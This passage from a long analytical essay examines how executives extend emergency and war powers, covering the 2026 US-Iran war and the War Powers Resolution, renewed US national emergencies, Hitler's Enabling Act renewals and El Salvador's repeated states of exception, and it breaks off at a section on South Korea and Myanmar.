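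Officials called the escort mission defensive and "separate and distinct" from the war. Earlier administrations had argued that forces who fire back while on a lawful mission are not being introduced into hostilities. That argument is reasonable for an escort, but it does not apply to a blockade, because American ships are the ones stopping other vessels.

Anderson also objects that the law covers situations where hostilities are imminent, which the executive's own lawyers have long taken to mean a serious risk to American forces from hostile fire. That risk had plainly persisted in and around Iran since February. He adds that the administration seems to have filed no new report for the blockade, the seizure of the *Toushka* or the escort mission. If these were new operations, each needed a report, and if they continued the old one, its deadline had passed. A group of senators repeated the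 point about the blockade in a June letter to the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (Sen. Kelly's office, *Letter to OLC*, 2026). The critics' argument is much stronger than the administration's.

### The votes of June and July

The missed deadline changed some votes. Senator Lisa Murkowski, a Republican who had opposed seven resolutions against the war, supported the eighth on May 13. She objected to efforts "to redefine 'hostilities'" so that a president could fight indefinitely, according to the news site Zeale.

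On June 3 the House passed a concurrent resolution directing Trump to remove American forces from the war. On June 16 the Senate rejected a separate measure, 47–48 (CBS News, *Senate rejects latest resolution to limit Trump's Iran war powers*). The next day Trump signed a memorandum with Iran, and the United States lifted the blockade. On June 23 the Senate adopted the House's resolution, 50–48, with four Republicans in favour (NPR, *In symbolic vote, Congress directs Trump to remove forces from Iran war*, 2026). It was the first time both chambers had approved such a direction to a president under the 1973 law, according to *US Senate joins House in voting to halt Iran war* (Zengerle, 2026). Two Republicans missed the vote, and if both had opposed the resolution, the tie would have defeated it (*On 10th attempt, Senate votes to stop Iran war*).

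The White House said the resolution had "no significance" (ABC News' *Congress passes war powers resolution, offering rare rebuke of Trump* (2026)), and it had a good legal basis after *Chadha*. The measure was a concurrent resolution, which Trump could not veto, and so it probably does not bind him. The Senate reversed course on a separate resolution the next day, after Trump had attacked the first vote.

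The United States resumed its strikes on July 7, which Trump blamed on Iranian attacks on merchant ships. In the administration's view, his notice to Congress, dated July 10, started another 60 days (Zengerle, *Trump sends Congress formal notice that Iran conflict has resumed*, 2026). The Navy reimposed the blockade on July 15. Trump did not carry out the June resolution, claiming that the new attacks were a new conflict (Office of Rep. Larson, *As Trump Renews Assault on Iran, Dems Prepare Another War Powers Resolution*, 2026).

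This claim was stronger than the one in May, because the two sides had signed an agreement and the blockade that critics cited had stopped for about four weeks. But the notice itself described the April ceasefire, the June memorandum and Iran's breach of it, which is the history of a single conflict. The reset also cannot excuse continuing the blockade past the first deadline, from May 1 to the middle of June.

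On July 23 the House passed its second resolution to end the war, 214–208, and a Senate attempt failed the same day, 47–49. Eighteen American troops had died by then, four of them since July 17 (Michigan Public's *For a 2nd time, House approves resolution to end the war*). A week later the Senate refused to advance another war powers measure, 49–50 (Washington Examiner's *Senate GOP blocks push to limit Trump's war powers* (2026)).

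The second 60 days ran out around September 7. On September 24 the Senate again fell one vote short of passing a war powers measure, 49–50, although Thom Tillis, a Republican, had joined the supporters (CBS News' *Iran war powers measure falls short in Senate, despite new GOP support*). By late November the Senate had also voted 48–51 against a resolution passed by the House (The Jerusalem Post's *US Senate rejects resolution curbing Trump's Iran war powers*).

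On December 3, nearly five months after the July notice, the blockade was still in place and had turned back 163 commercial vessels. Trump posted that day that the United States was "kicking the hell out of Iran" and doing so "without even using major force" (CBS News' *Iran claims more tankers hitting sea mines in Strait of Hormuz*).

### Does the deadline do anything?

Courts have not enforced the 60-day limit. Judges have dismissed earlier suits over it without deciding whether the president broke the law, often because the plaintiffs were a few members of Congress who could not show an injury of their own. Several judges left open the possibility of ruling in a case where Congress as a whole had clearly opposed the president. The June vote came closer to that than the failed attempts before it, but the resolution had no legal force and a contrary vote followed a day later, so it would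 give a lawsuit only weak support. Anderson thinks service members ordered into the fighting would find it easier to get into court, as soldiers facing deployment did during the Vietnam War.

*Reasserting Congressional War Powers* (Ruhl 2026) concludes that the Resolution has failed to restrain presidents and works mainly as a minimal reporting framework. Anderson is more hopeful. He observes that presidents adjust the pace and scope of their operations so they can claim to comply, and that a long war makes them depend more on Congress. The Iran war partly supports both views. The deadline forced Trump to state a legal position and gave wavering senators a reason to change sides, but it did not end the blockade.

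### Cutting one war into several

Trump's July notice followed a method that the Reagan administration pioneered. In 1987 and 1988, during the Iran-Iraq War, the US Navy escorted American-flagged ships through the Persian Gulf and repeatedly fought Iranian forces in what became known as the Tanker War. Reagan reported the clashes to Congress as separate events, sometimes adding that the administration considered the matter closed. Each closure stopped the 60-day clock, and the next clash started a new one. Just Security counts at least ten months of what was really one conflict.

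When Iran later sued the United States at the International Court of Justice, American lawyers argued the opposite. To show that the US attacks had been proportionate, they asked the judges to consider the whole threat from Iran, including a "recurring pattern of attacks".

Brian Finucane, a contributor to the Just Security analysis, calls this method of counting each clash separately "salami-slicing". It suits clashes that really are isolated, since a navy that exchanges fire once and sails on should not need a vote of Congress two months later. But the president decides when each clash has ended. In 2014 the Obama administration reported its airstrikes on the Islamic State almost weekly before it turned to the 2001 authorization, which meant the 60-day limit no longer applied.

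### Calling it something else

Obama had avoided the deadline differently in Libya. American forces joined a bombing campaign there in March 2011, and he reported it to Congress as the law requires. The bombing continued after the 60 days ran out. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel disagreed, but the administration argued that the operation no longer amounted to hostilities. The administration based this on four reasons taken together: the mission was limited, with the United States supporting its NATO allies; American forces faced little danger; the fighting was unlikely to escalate; and the means were modest, partly because the strikes on ground targets used Predator drones. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee, led by Obama's fellow Democrat John Kerry, rejected this argument and approved a text stating that the operations, including the drone strikes, were hostilities.

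The second Trump administration went further with its attacks on boats it accused of carrying drugs. It reported the first strikes to Congress in September 2025. In November, as the 60 days ran out, an unnamed senior official told the *Washington Post* that the Resolution concerned only "placing U.S. service-members in harm's way". Uncrewed aircraft launched from ships were carrying out most of the strikes, the official said, and the boats were too far away for their crews to hurt any Americans. Just Security points out that nothing about the operation had changed. The September report made sense only if the strikes were hostilities, because the other reasons for reporting, such as sending combat-ready troops into a foreign country, did not apply.

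### A force without troops

The official's reasoning implies that the 60-day limit protects American troops from being left in an undeclared war. That was part of its purpose after Vietnam. But the Resolution's stated purpose is to ensure that Congress and the president decide together whether to enter hostilities, and people being bombed are in hostilities whether or not anyone aboard the aircraft can be hurt.

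If only danger to American troops starts the 60-day clock, it may never start for an autonomous force. Armed machines could patrol a coast for years and sink hundreds of boats without putting one American at risk. A president would also have a reason to use machines instead of soldiers in any campaign he did not want Congress to vote on.

An unnamed official offered this reading, and no court has endorsed it. The Libya argument relied on four factors together, two of which concerned the safety of American forces and the use of drones. The reading also fits poorly when the enemy can hit back. Iran killed six American soldiers in a single drone attack in Kuwait, so Americans were clearly in danger in that war, no matter how many US strikes used drones. Under this reading, the limit would therefore stop applying mainly in campaigns against people who cannot attack American troops.

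In 2023 Congress added a reporting duty that would still apply. As Anderson describes it, the president must report any attack or fighting that American forces take part in, even in self-defence, if Congress has not authorized it and the older rules do not already cover it. A strike by an uncrewed aircraft fits that description even if no American was in danger. The president only has to report the strike, and this duty does not start a 60-day clock.

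## US national emergencies renewed every year by the president

In 1973, the year Congress passed the War Powers Resolution, a special Senate committee found four old national emergencies still in force. Franklin Roosevelt declared the oldest in March 1933, during a run on the banks. Harry Truman declared another in December 1950 for the Korean War. Richard Nixon declared the other two, over a postal strike in 1970 and a monetary crisis in 1971.

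These declarations activated 470 provisions of federal law, according to the Senate Special Committee on the Termination of the National Emergency's *Summary of Emergency Power Statutes* (1973). The provisions let a president seize property, send forces abroad, take control of transport and communications, and institute martial law. The committee's co-chairmen, the Democrat Frank Church and the Republican Charles Mathias, wrote that the powers together were enough to "rule the country without reference to normal constitutional processes". Nobody in the government had a complete list of these laws, so the committee's staff compiled one.

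Hundreds of the powers had gone unused, but a president could revive them by signing an order, and presidents had already used some well beyond their original purpose. After the First World War, Woodrow Wilson gave up his wartime authority and asked Congress to repeal the laws behind it. Congress kept only two, one of them the Trading With the Enemy Act of 1917. In 1933 Roosevelt used that act to close the banks, although its drafters had meant it only for war. Later presidents used Truman's Korean War emergency to obtain powers for the war in Vietnam, according to Little (2025), in *What Is a National Emergency, and How Often Do Presidents Declare Them*.

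### The National Emergencies Act of 1976

After three years of work, the Senate Special Committee on National Emergencies and Delegated Emergency Powers (1976) regretted in its final report that Congress had still not passed the law the committee wanted. Congress passed the National Emergencies Act in September 1976. The act ended the four existing emergencies after a two-year delay and set rules for new ones.

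Under the Act, the president still decides alone whether an emergency exists, but he must declare it specifically, send the declaration to Congress immediately and publish it (Counsel Stack, *Declaration of national emergency by President*). He must also name the laws he intends to use. This was a change from Nixon's 1971 proclamation, which was so general that it could have activated a large share of all emergency laws.

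An emergency lapses on its anniversary unless the president publishes a notice continuing it and sends the notice to Congress within the 90 days before that date. The Act sets no limit on the number of renewals. It also directs each chamber to meet at least every six months to consider a vote on ending the emergency.

### Ninety-one declarations

The June 2026 edition of the Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act*, a running list kept by a law and policy institute at New York University, contains 91 declarations. About 50 were still in force, 24 of them more than ten years old and 12 at least twenty. The number in force has been rising. POGO's *Bipartisan Coalition Urges Senate Leadership to Allow a Vote*, a letter from campaigners for reform, put it at 34 in 2019, and Little gives about 40 for January 2025. By late August 2026, President Trump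 had declared one more emergency, on foreign-made equipment for the power grid.

The oldest of these emergencies concerns Iran. Jimmy Carter declared it on November 14, 1979, ten days after militants seized the American embassy in Tehran, and used it to freeze the Iranian government's property. Iran freed the hostages on the day Ronald Reagan took office in January 1981. Reagan nevertheless renewed the emergency every year, and so has every president since. An Iran emergency is easier to justify in 2026, when the two countries have been at war, than it was for most of that time, but presidents renewed the declaration Carter made over the hostages even in the quiet years.

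Some emergencies have outlasted the measures presidents first took under them. George W. Bush declared one in May 2003 to protect an Iraqi development fund. Barack Obama ended the main provisions of Bush's order in 2014 but left the emergency in place because later orders had attached other sanctions to it. Donald Trump renewed it in May 2026. In February 2026 the Supreme Court struck down the global tariffs Trump had imposed under emergency powers. He ended the tariffs that month but renewed the underlying trade emergency in March.

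Presidents ended most of the emergencies that are no longer in force, often by folding an old one into a new one. Only about five expired because nobody renewed them, including the one for the 2009 flu pandemic. A second Iran emergency, declared in 1995, technically lapsed for two months in 2018 with little reaction because Trump renewed it late, and it is in force today. Congress has ended only one emergency under the Act, the one for COVID-19, through a resolution that Joe Biden signed in April 2023.

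### What a renewal notice contains

A renewal notice is about a paragraph long. Trump's notice of August 29, 2025, published in the Federal Register as *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Certain Terrorist Attacks* (2025), cites the section of the Act that allows renewal and gives one reason, that "the terrorist threat continues". The emergency and the powers adopted to deal with it must therefore, according to the notice, stay in effect for another year. Biden's notice of September 2024 used the same sentences with a different date. *House Document 119-88*, Trump's letter sending the 2025 notice to Congress, gives the same reason in slightly different words.

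The notice doesn't name an armed group, describe a plot or list the powers the military is still using, so Congress would have nothing specific to dispute. The stated reason is so broad that it would hold in any year when someone might attack Americans. The declaration referred to "the continuing and immediate threat of further attacks", which in September 2001 meant a second wave of attacks by the people who had just destroyed the World Trade Center.

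In September 2026, Trump renewed the post-9/11 national emergency for the 25th year in a row, giving the same explanation as before (Zhang, 2026, *Trump Renews Post-9/11 National Emergency for 25th Year in a Row*). Although it expires each year unless renewed, the emergency has so far lasted as long as the open-ended authorization for the use of military force.

Presidents can also renew several emergencies at once. On January 12, 2026, Trump continued five in a single notice, covering the southern border, drug cartels and the tariffs on Canada, Mexico and China (AILA's *President Trump Issues Continuation of Multiple National Emergencies* (2026) reproduces its heading). On November 5 the Congressional Record carried four more renewals, including the one for Iran. Bureaucracy Times' *Two Minutes on the Floor, Four Emergencies Renewed, and a Nuclear Rulebook* (2026) reports that the House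 met for two minutes that day and the Senate for 29 seconds.

### The emergency of September 14, 2001

Bush's proclamation followed the Act's rules and named nine sections of law, nearly all about military staffing. The most important, section 12302 of the military code, lets the armed forces order up to a million reservists at a time to active duty without their consent for up to 24 months. Others lift the legal limits on the size of the forces and the number of senior officers, or let the Coast Guard recall retired members. According to Little, the emergency also allows stop-loss, which keeps service members in uniform past the end of their agreed time.

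Bush declared the emergency after the September 11 attacks on New York and Washington, and calling up reservists to guard airports and fly patrols over American cities suited that purpose well. He then added powers to it, including authority in November 2001 to build military facilities without the usual approval from Congress and a power over officers' appointments in December 2003. The purpose widened too. From 2003 the military used the emergency to call up reservists for the war in Iraq, a country that had no part in the September 11 attacks, and later for the campaign against the Islamic State.

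The last expansion on the Brennan Center's list dates from October 2017, when Trump added the power to recall retired service members. The Pentagon said this would let the Air Force bring back up to 1,000 retired pilots to ease a shortage. The shortage was real, but it was a problem of pay and training that Congress could have dealt with by ordinary law. The Air Force said at the time that it had no plans to use the power, and the renewals since then have kept it available.

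Presidents have relied on newer emergencies for some recent call-ups. In December 2021 Biden declared one to impose sanctions on foreigners in the drug trade. In April 2023 he used it to authorize a call-up of reservists against international drug trafficking. He did not have to declare a new emergency to go from freezing bank accounts to mobilizing troops. Trump's January 2025 declaration of an emergency at the southern border invoked section 12302 directly.

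These examples show a weakness in the requirement to name the laws. The president can later add more laws, by executive order, to any emergency still in force. According to Little, a declaration can make 150 or more powers available. A president who renews an old emergency to keep sanctions in place therefore also keeps the ability to use other powers under it.

### Why Congress seldom ends one

The president both holds these powers and decides whether to renew them. Continuing an emergency requires signing a short notice, while letting it lapse means losing powers and taking the blame if something then goes wrong. Few officeholders would let an emergency lapse without outside pressure, which the Act relied on Congress to supply.

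For more than forty years, neither chamber held the vote that the Act tells them to consider every six months, and nothing happened as a result. Opponents of Reagan's 1985 trade embargo on Nicaragua argued in court that his emergency had ended because Congress had skipped its review. A federal appeals court rejected the argument in 1987, reasoning that the provision gives members a chance to force a vote but does not end an emergency if they don't. An emergency does lapse if the president fails to renew it each year.

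Congress first voted on whether to end a national emergency in 2019, after Trump declared one to pay for a wall on the Mexican border. Members voted because they opposed that particular emergency, and Congress did not start voting on a regular schedule afterward. Both chambers voted twice that year to end it, but Trump vetoed both resolutions and attempts to override him failed. Biden ended the emergency on his first day in office in January 2021, five days after Trump had renewed it. Trump declared it again on the first day of his second term in January 2025.

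The Act at first let Congress end an emergency by concurrent resolution, which the president cannot veto, but *INS v. Chadha* undid that provision, as it had the one in the War Powers Resolution. Congress now needs a two-thirds majority to overcome a veto, a threshold that *One Emergency After Another* (Diamond 2026), an environmental lawyer's article on the legal site Lawfare, calls "effectively insurmountable".

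Congress has sometimes weakened its own position further. In March 2025 the House adopted a rule that the remaining days of its session would not count toward the calendar days needed to force a vote on ending the tariff emergencies that Trump had declared the month before. The majority did this to spare members the vote.

Courts offer limited help because judges often consider the existence of an emergency a political question and decline to rule on it. They are more willing to rule on whether a law allows what the president did under it, which is how the tariffs were struck down. But Diamond counts nearly 100 provisions whose only condition is that the president has declared an emergency, so judges who won't review the declaration have little else to consider.

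His main example is the energy emergency that Trump declared in January 2025 on the grounds that the country produced too little energy. Federal agencies used it to keep coal plants open and shorten environmental reviews, while the administration was blocking wind power. Trump renewed it a year later with no further explanation. The war with Iran has since disrupted energy markets, which gives the emergency a better factual basis than it had when Trump declared or renewed it.

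### The case for renewing

Most of these emergencies are less dramatic than the word suggests. By the Brennan Center's count, all but seven of the 91 involve the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. This 1977 law, the usual legal basis for American sanctions, lets a president who has declared an emergency over a foreign threat freeze foreigners' property and block transactions with them. The renewed emergencies cover, among others, North Korea, Russia's actions in Ukraine, warring parties in South Sudan and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and the spread of weapons of mass destruction.

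Presidents of both parties have kept sanctions of this kind, and Congress has generally accepted this. If the emergencies lapsed, the people whose conduct led to the freeze would regain access to their assets. Sanctions are also partly bargaining tools, so a president needs to be able to keep them until the other side makes concessions. In this view, yearly renewal is a formality that keeps an agreed policy legal, and the absence of votes in Congress shows consent.

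Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center, a leading critic of the practice, accepts part of this description. She told Little that the Iran emergency continues because the sanctions began under it "and we still want to do them", and added that the hostage crisis "is not currently an emergency". She objects to presidents basing a lasting policy on a permission designed for a crisis.

The law that authorized US export controls was temporary, and Congress repeatedly let it expire without agreeing on a replacement. Between 1983 and 2001, presidents declared six emergencies, all titled "Continuation of Export Control Regulations", to keep the rules in force despite the gap in legislation. Few people in either party wanted exporters to be free to sell military technology to anyone, but the emergencies in effect canceled an expiry date that Congress had written. Trump renewed the last of the six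 in August 2025, seven years after Congress passed a permanent law covering most of the subject.

The defence convincingly supports the sanctions, but it is a weak argument for imposing them through emergency declarations. If both parties want a sanction, Congress can put it in an ordinary law, as it has done with some of those on Iran and Russia. Emergencies that open military or domestic powers are also becoming more common, and the defence does not justify them. By Diamond's count, Trump issued roughly as many emergency orders outside the sanctions law in one year as any other president this century had in a whole presidency.

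### The ARTICLE ONE Act

The main reform bill, the ARTICLE ONE Act, would end an emergency after 30 days unless both chambers voted to approve it. *Bill Would Require Congressional Approval of "National Emergencies"* (Aftergood, 2019) described an early Senate version as inverting the existing rule, under which an emergency can continue if Congress does nothing. According to the Brennan Center, an approved emergency could last a year, and each renewal would need another vote. A president could still act at once in a crisis, but would need a majority in both chambers to continue the emergency and could no longer rely on a veto to preserve it.

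The bill would also make the notices more informative. According to *The ARTICLE ONE Act*, a summary by Protect Democracy, an advocacy group that supports the bill, a president would have to report the circumstances behind a declaration, its likely duration and the powers he meant to use, and then report again every six months. Members of Congress could compare those statements with what happened.

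Voting separately on each of some 50 emergencies would take up much of Congress's year, so the sponsors have had to decide how to handle those used for sanctions. The 2019 Senate version kept the old rule for emergencies that used only the sanctions law. This exemption made the bill easier to pass, but it would have kept most of the longest-running emergencies, including the one over Iran, out of the new rule.

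Reform has had unusually broad support. Earlier bills attracted senators from Bernie Sanders on the left to Ted Cruz on the right, according to Protect Democracy's *How the ARTICLE ONE Act fixes a glaring gap in emergency powers*. A Senate committee approved the ARTICLE ONE Act 12–2 in July 2019, and a House committee approved another version in September 2024, but neither became law. A president can veto a bill that limits his powers, just as he can veto a resolution ending an emergency, and members of his party are reluctant to override him. Interest in reform also tends to rise in whichever party has just lost the White House.

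Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, and Steve Cohen, a Tennessee Democrat, reintroduced the bill in the House on August 20, 2026 (Office of Rep. Steve Cohen, *Congressmen Cohen and Roy Reintroduce Bipartisan ARTICLE ONE Act Requiring Congressional Approval*, 2026). Andy Biggs, an Arizona Republican, had already proposed a similar 30-day limit in the *Limiting Emergency Powers Act of 2025* (U.S. House, 2025), which went to three committees. Both bills, like the one to repeal the 2001 authorization, will lapse in early January 2027 unless they pass first. The emergency declared in September 2001 will run until at least September 14, 2027, unless the president or Congress ends it sooner.

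## Emergency powers renewed by loyal legislatures in Germany and El Salvador

The ARTICLE ONE Act would give Congress the power to renew emergencies, but this works only if legislators are able to refuse. Hitler's government made laws under an act that expired on a set date unless extended. The German parliament extended it twice, and Hitler extended it himself the third time. El Salvador's government has held emergency powers on 30-day terms since 2022, and its Legislative Assembly has extended them 57 times. Both legislatures were captured renewers, bodies that on paper decide separately from the holder of a power but whose votes the holder controls.

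### The Reichstag Fire Decree

On February 27, 1933, four weeks after Hitler became chancellor, a Dutch militant named Marinus van der Lubbe set fire to the Reichstag, the German parliament building. The government falsely presented the fire as part of a communist plot, and the next day President Paul von Hindenburg signed an emergency decree. Its preamble describes it as "a defensive measure against communist acts of violence endangering the state", according to the English translation in the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's article *Reichstag Fire Decree*.

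The decree suspended seven articles of the constitution "until further notice". Police could now imprison people without charge, search homes, open letters and shut down newspapers and meetings. The national government could also take over the powers of any German state that failed to keep order, supposedly for a limited time.

The decree's preamble named communists, but its articles did not limit the powers to use against them. Police arrested thousands of Communists and Social Democrats while the Nazi election campaign continued unhindered, according to German History in Documents and Images' *Decree of the Reich President for the Protection of the People*. In June 1933 Prussia, the largest state, used the decree to ban the Jehovah's Witnesses, a religious group that kept out of politics.

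The regime also based later laws on the decree, including some that let it confiscate the property of communists and other "enemies of the state". The legal magazine JUSTICE describes how the Gestapo, the secret police, used these laws in one case. Ernst Fraenkel, a labour lawyer, had won a pay dispute in court for employees dismissed by an association, but the Gestapo seized the association's assets, including the money owed to the employees, and paid it into the Prussian treasury.

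Fraenkel fled Germany in September 1938. According to Wildt (2011), someone at the French embassy had helped him send the manuscript of a book about the regime out of the country shortly before. The blog essay *The dual state (1938)* (2025) quotes his judgment that the fire decree was the "constitutional charter of the Third Reich".

The constitution allowed the Reichstag to demand the repeal of such a decree, but the deputies most likely to do so were among the first people the police arrested. Because the decree had no expiry date, Hitler never needed a vote to keep it, and it remained in force until 1945.

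### The Enabling Act and its four-year limit

The decree let the government act against its opponents, but Hitler also wanted to make laws without parliament. The Enabling Act, which the Reichstag passed on March 23, 1933, let his cabinet enact laws, even ones that departed from the constitution. The act was to expire on April 1, 1937, or earlier if another government replaced Hitler's. It barred the cabinet from abolishing the Reichstag or the Reichsrat, the chamber that represented the states, and left the president's rights untouched.

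An act of this kind required two-thirds of all deputies to attend and two-thirds of those present to vote in favour. Morsey's document collection *Das »Ermächtigungsgesetz« vom 24. März 1933* (2010) reproduces cabinet minutes in which ministers planned how to meet these requirements. On March 15 Wilhelm Frick, the interior minister, calculated that 432 deputies had to attend if the government counted the 81 elected Communists, but only 378 if it did not. Hermann Göring suggested expelling some Social Democrats from the chamber if necessary. The governing parties also changed the rules so that absent deputies could count as present, although enough deputies attended anyway.

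The act passed by 444 votes to 94, with only Social Democrats voting against. The government had kept out all 81 Communists, and 26 Social Democrats were in custody, in hiding or abroad. If the 72 Catholic Centre Party deputies who voted yes had voted no, the act would still have passed, 372 to 166. If the 107 missing opponents had also been there to vote no, it would have failed. The fire decree thus helped to produce the act's majority. Unlike the act, the decree did not need to be renewed.

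Hitler assured the deputies that he would use his new authority only in limited cases. In 1947 a committee of the state parliament of Württemberg-Baden questioned former deputies about their votes. Joseph Ersing of the Centre Party testified that Hitler's promises had persuaded his party that Hitler would not abuse the act. Reinhold Maier of the small liberal State Party said that he had believed none of the promises but had hoped to keep some sort of parliament alive. He also argued that events would have taken the same course without the act.

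These witnesses had an interest in making their votes look harmless, but Erich Roßmann, a Social Democrat, also thought the act had neither strengthened nor slowed Hitler. Another Social Democrat, Fritz Ulrich, said that without the act the Nazis would have used violence more openly. On this evidence, the act and its later renewals mainly gave Hitler an appearance of legality.

### Three renewals

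Little of what the Enabling Act had promised to protect remained by its first expiry date. In July 1933 the government made the Nazi Party the only legal party. In January 1934 a Reichstag without opposition passed a law that let the cabinet make new constitutional law, with no time limit. The cabinet abolished the Reichsrat two weeks later, and in August 1934 Hitler took over the presidency when Hindenburg died.

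In January 1937 government lawyers debated, in letters that Morsey prints, whether the Enabling Act needed renewing. Franz Albrecht Medicus of the interior ministry thought the cabinet could carry on without it, since a cabinet that could change the constitution could surely pass ordinary laws. Friedrich Wilhelm Kritzinger of the justice ministry objected that asking the Reichstag for permission would imply that it stood above Hitler. Hitler first considered a new law that would let him issue legislation himself after consulting the cabinet. On January 26 he told the cabinet he preferred a simple extension for "psychological reasons", especially with foreign opinion in mind.

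On January 30, 1937, the fourth anniversary of Hitler's appointment as chancellor, the Reichstag voted unanimously to extend the Enabling Act to April 1, 1941. Every deputy had entered parliament on the Nazi list, so the vote could only confirm what Hitler had decided four days earlier.

The Reichstag renewed the act a second time on January 30, 1939, more than two years before it was due to expire. Earlier that day, an official had given Hitler a note explaining when the act would end. Hitler asked for an extension to May 10, 1943, and the official drafted the law. The chamber now had 855 deputies, including members from annexed Austria and the Sudetenland, the border region taken from Czechoslovakia. Frick told them that the extension would last until the next Reichstag could itself exercise the power to legislate.

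That Reichstag never came into being. In October 1942 Frick advised that an election was impossible during the war and proposed extending the act again. Hitler planned to have the Reichstag do this on January 30, 1943, but decided six days beforehand not to hold the session. In March Hans Ficker, an official at his chancellery, listed the remaining options. One was to let the act lapse silently, because the public assumed that the government made the laws and only a few lawyers would remember where the power came from.

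Hitler instead signed a decree on May 10, 1943, the day the act expired, ordering the cabinet to keep using the act's powers. He reserved the right to have the Reichstag confirm this later, but the Reichstag never did. He was now openly renewing his own power, as American presidents do with national emergencies. The change had no practical effect, because he had also decided the two earlier renewals. The act ended only when the Allies repealed it in September 1945.

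According to figures in Morsey, the government enacted 986 laws between the passage of the Enabling Act and the end of the war. The Reichstag enacted only seven, two of which extended the act.

### El Salvador's 30-day rule

Gangs killed more than 80 people in El Salvador in late March 2022. On March 27 the Legislative Assembly approved a state of exception (*régimen de excepción*) requested by President Nayib Bukele. According to *Asamblea prórroga el régimen de excepción una vez más* (2026), a Diario Co Latino report on the latest renewal, the measure suspends the right to legal defence, the limit on how long police may hold someone, and the privacy of correspondence. Police can now hold a detainee for 15 days before a court appearance, instead of 72 hours.

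El Salvador's constitution limits a suspension of rights to 30 days. The Assembly may extend it by a new decree for another 30 days, but only if the circumstances that led to it continue. Otherwise the rights return automatically. Three-quarters of all deputies must agree to suspend the right to a defence or the limit on detention. Both the time limit and the required majority are stricter than those in the ARTICLE ONE Act.

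The Assembly has followed the rule, but the rule has not ended the state of exception. On November 24, 2026, the Assembly approved the 57th extension, to December 27. Diario Co Latino's *Asamblea concede prórroga 56 del régimen de excepción* (2026) reported that 57 of the 60 deputies voted for the previous extension in October. The same number had approved the 52nd in June and the 55th in September.

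Bukele's party, Nuevas Ideas, won 56 of the Assembly's 84 seats in 2021. When the new Assembly met that May, the majority dismissed the attorney general and the five judges of the Supreme Court's constitutional chamber. The replacement judges ruled that Bukele could run for immediate re-election, which earlier judges had understood the constitution to forbid. In 2023 the Assembly cut its size to 60 seats, and in 2024 the party won 54 of them.

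In Germany, the emergency helped the holder of the powers capture the legislature, whereas in El Salvador the president's party won its majority at the polls before the emergency began. Salvadoran deputies also run in contested elections, and the few opponents still in the Assembly can vote no without being imprisoned for it. Deputies who freely support a popular president are loyal but not necessarily captured. But in 2021, almost a year before the emergency, the president's party removed the judges who could have examined whether the circumstances of March 2022 still existed, and no other party has enough seats to block an extension.

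### Arrests and homicides

News Millenium's *Aprueban prórroga de régimen de excepción para continuar combate a pandillas* (2026) gives an official total of 92,414 captured members of criminal groups by late June 2026. In September, *Prorrogan el régimen de excepción que suma más de 93,000 arrestos* (2026), in Panama's La Prensa, put arrests above 93,000, about 1.5 percent of El Salvador's population. Arrests have averaged about 57 a day since March 2022, but police made no more than about 18 a day between the two reports.

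El Salvador's homicide rate fell from 106.3 per 100,000 people in 2015, according to News Millenium's *Asamblea Legislativa aprueba prórroga del régimen de excepción* (2026), to an official 1.9 in 2024. By late September 2026, the government had counted 1,326 days without a homicide since Bukele took office in June 2019, 1,212 of them after the emergency began. That is roughly one day in nine before the emergency and nearly three in four since.

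The official figures omit some deaths, including those of people police kill in what they describe as clashes with gangs, but no plausible correction would erase a change this large. People in neighbourhoods where gangs used to extort shopkeepers and kill those who crossed from rival territory have good reason to value the change.

It is harder to say how much of the fall the emergency caused. The homicide rate had already dropped to about 18 by 2021, so more than four-fifths of the decline since 2015 happened before the emergency. The US Treasury and the Salvadoran news site El Faro have attributed part of the drop under Bukele to secret deals between his officials and gang leaders, which the government denies. On their account, the killings of March 2022 followed the collapse of a deal. The mass arrests are still the most obvious explanation for the later fall, since they took most gang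 members off the streets and killings stayed low afterwards.

### People arrested without gang ties

Human rights organizations, including Human Rights Watch and the Salvadoran group Cristosal, report that police have arrested many people with no gang ties, some after anonymous tips and others because of a tattoo or an address. The organizations have also documented torture and hundreds of deaths in custody. Detainees can wait years for a trial, and judges hear cases against large groups at once, which makes it hard for an innocent person to answer the accusation.

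These groups also say that the authorities have stretched the suspension of rights, which is not limited to gang suspects, by using it against trade unionists, community leaders and critics of the government. In May 2025 police arrested Ruth López, a lawyer who led Cristosal's work on corruption. Prosecutors accused her of embezzlement, a charge with no connection to gangs, and she waited about two weeks for her first court hearing, which the ordinary 72-hour limit would not have allowed. Cristosal moved its staff out of the country two months after her arrest.

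The government rejects the charge of political persecution and treats wrongful arrests as mistakes that it corrects. In November 2024 Bukele said the authorities had released 8,000 innocent people. He has also accused human rights groups of caring more about criminals than about the people those criminals killed. The releases show that the authorities correct some errors, but 8,000 is a large number of people to have imprisoned wrongly, and some spent many months in prison before their release.

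Bukele's strongest defence of the emergency is that Salvadorans support it. He won re-election in February 2024 with about 85 percent of the vote while it was in force, and polls have repeatedly found large majorities in favour of it. These results are an imperfect guide to public opinion, because some people may hesitate to criticise the government when police can detain them so easily. But fear alone is unlikely to explain such wide margins, given how much safer daily life has become. In Germany, the Nazis had banned every other party before the first renewal, so voters had no comparable chance to reject it.

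Majority support does not answer the complaint, because the suspended rights protect individuals from wrongful detention, and most people who approve of the emergency have never needed those rights.

### A condition that success cannot end

The Salvadoran emergency was a response to a wave of killings that ended within days. On a narrow reading of the constitution, the condition that justified it ended in the spring of 2022. On a broader reading, that condition was the gangs' power, which took far longer to break. The government now relies on a third reading, and the October decree extended the emergency to preserve the results already achieved, according to News Millenium's *Nueva prórroga del régimen de excepción garantizará la continuidad del clima* (2026). In November the government added that police intelligence had detected criminal groups with members in other countries, Diario Co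 Latino reported.

The argument for preserving results has some basis. Gangs can recruit again, tens of thousands of detainees are still awaiting trial, and people could die if the government relaxed the emergency too early. But under this reasoning both a rise in killings and an absence of killings justify the emergency, so no crime figure could show that it is no longer needed. The government could test its claim by restoring the suspended rights in a few of the safest districts, while keeping ordinary policing and existing prison sentences in place, and watching whether violence returned. The Assembly has instead kept the suspension nationwide through all 57 extensions.

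## Armies that took power under emergency rule in South Korea and Myanmar

In South Korea and Myanmar, generals used emergency powers to take control of the state, unlike in Germany and El Salvador, where civilian politicians held the powers and loyal legislators renewed them. Chun Doo-hwan already held a post under South Korea's martial law when he began seizing power in December 1979. Myanmar's commander-in-chief, Min Aung Hlaing, acquired emergency powers on February 1, 2021, the day his soldiers arrested the president.

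### Martial law after a president's murder

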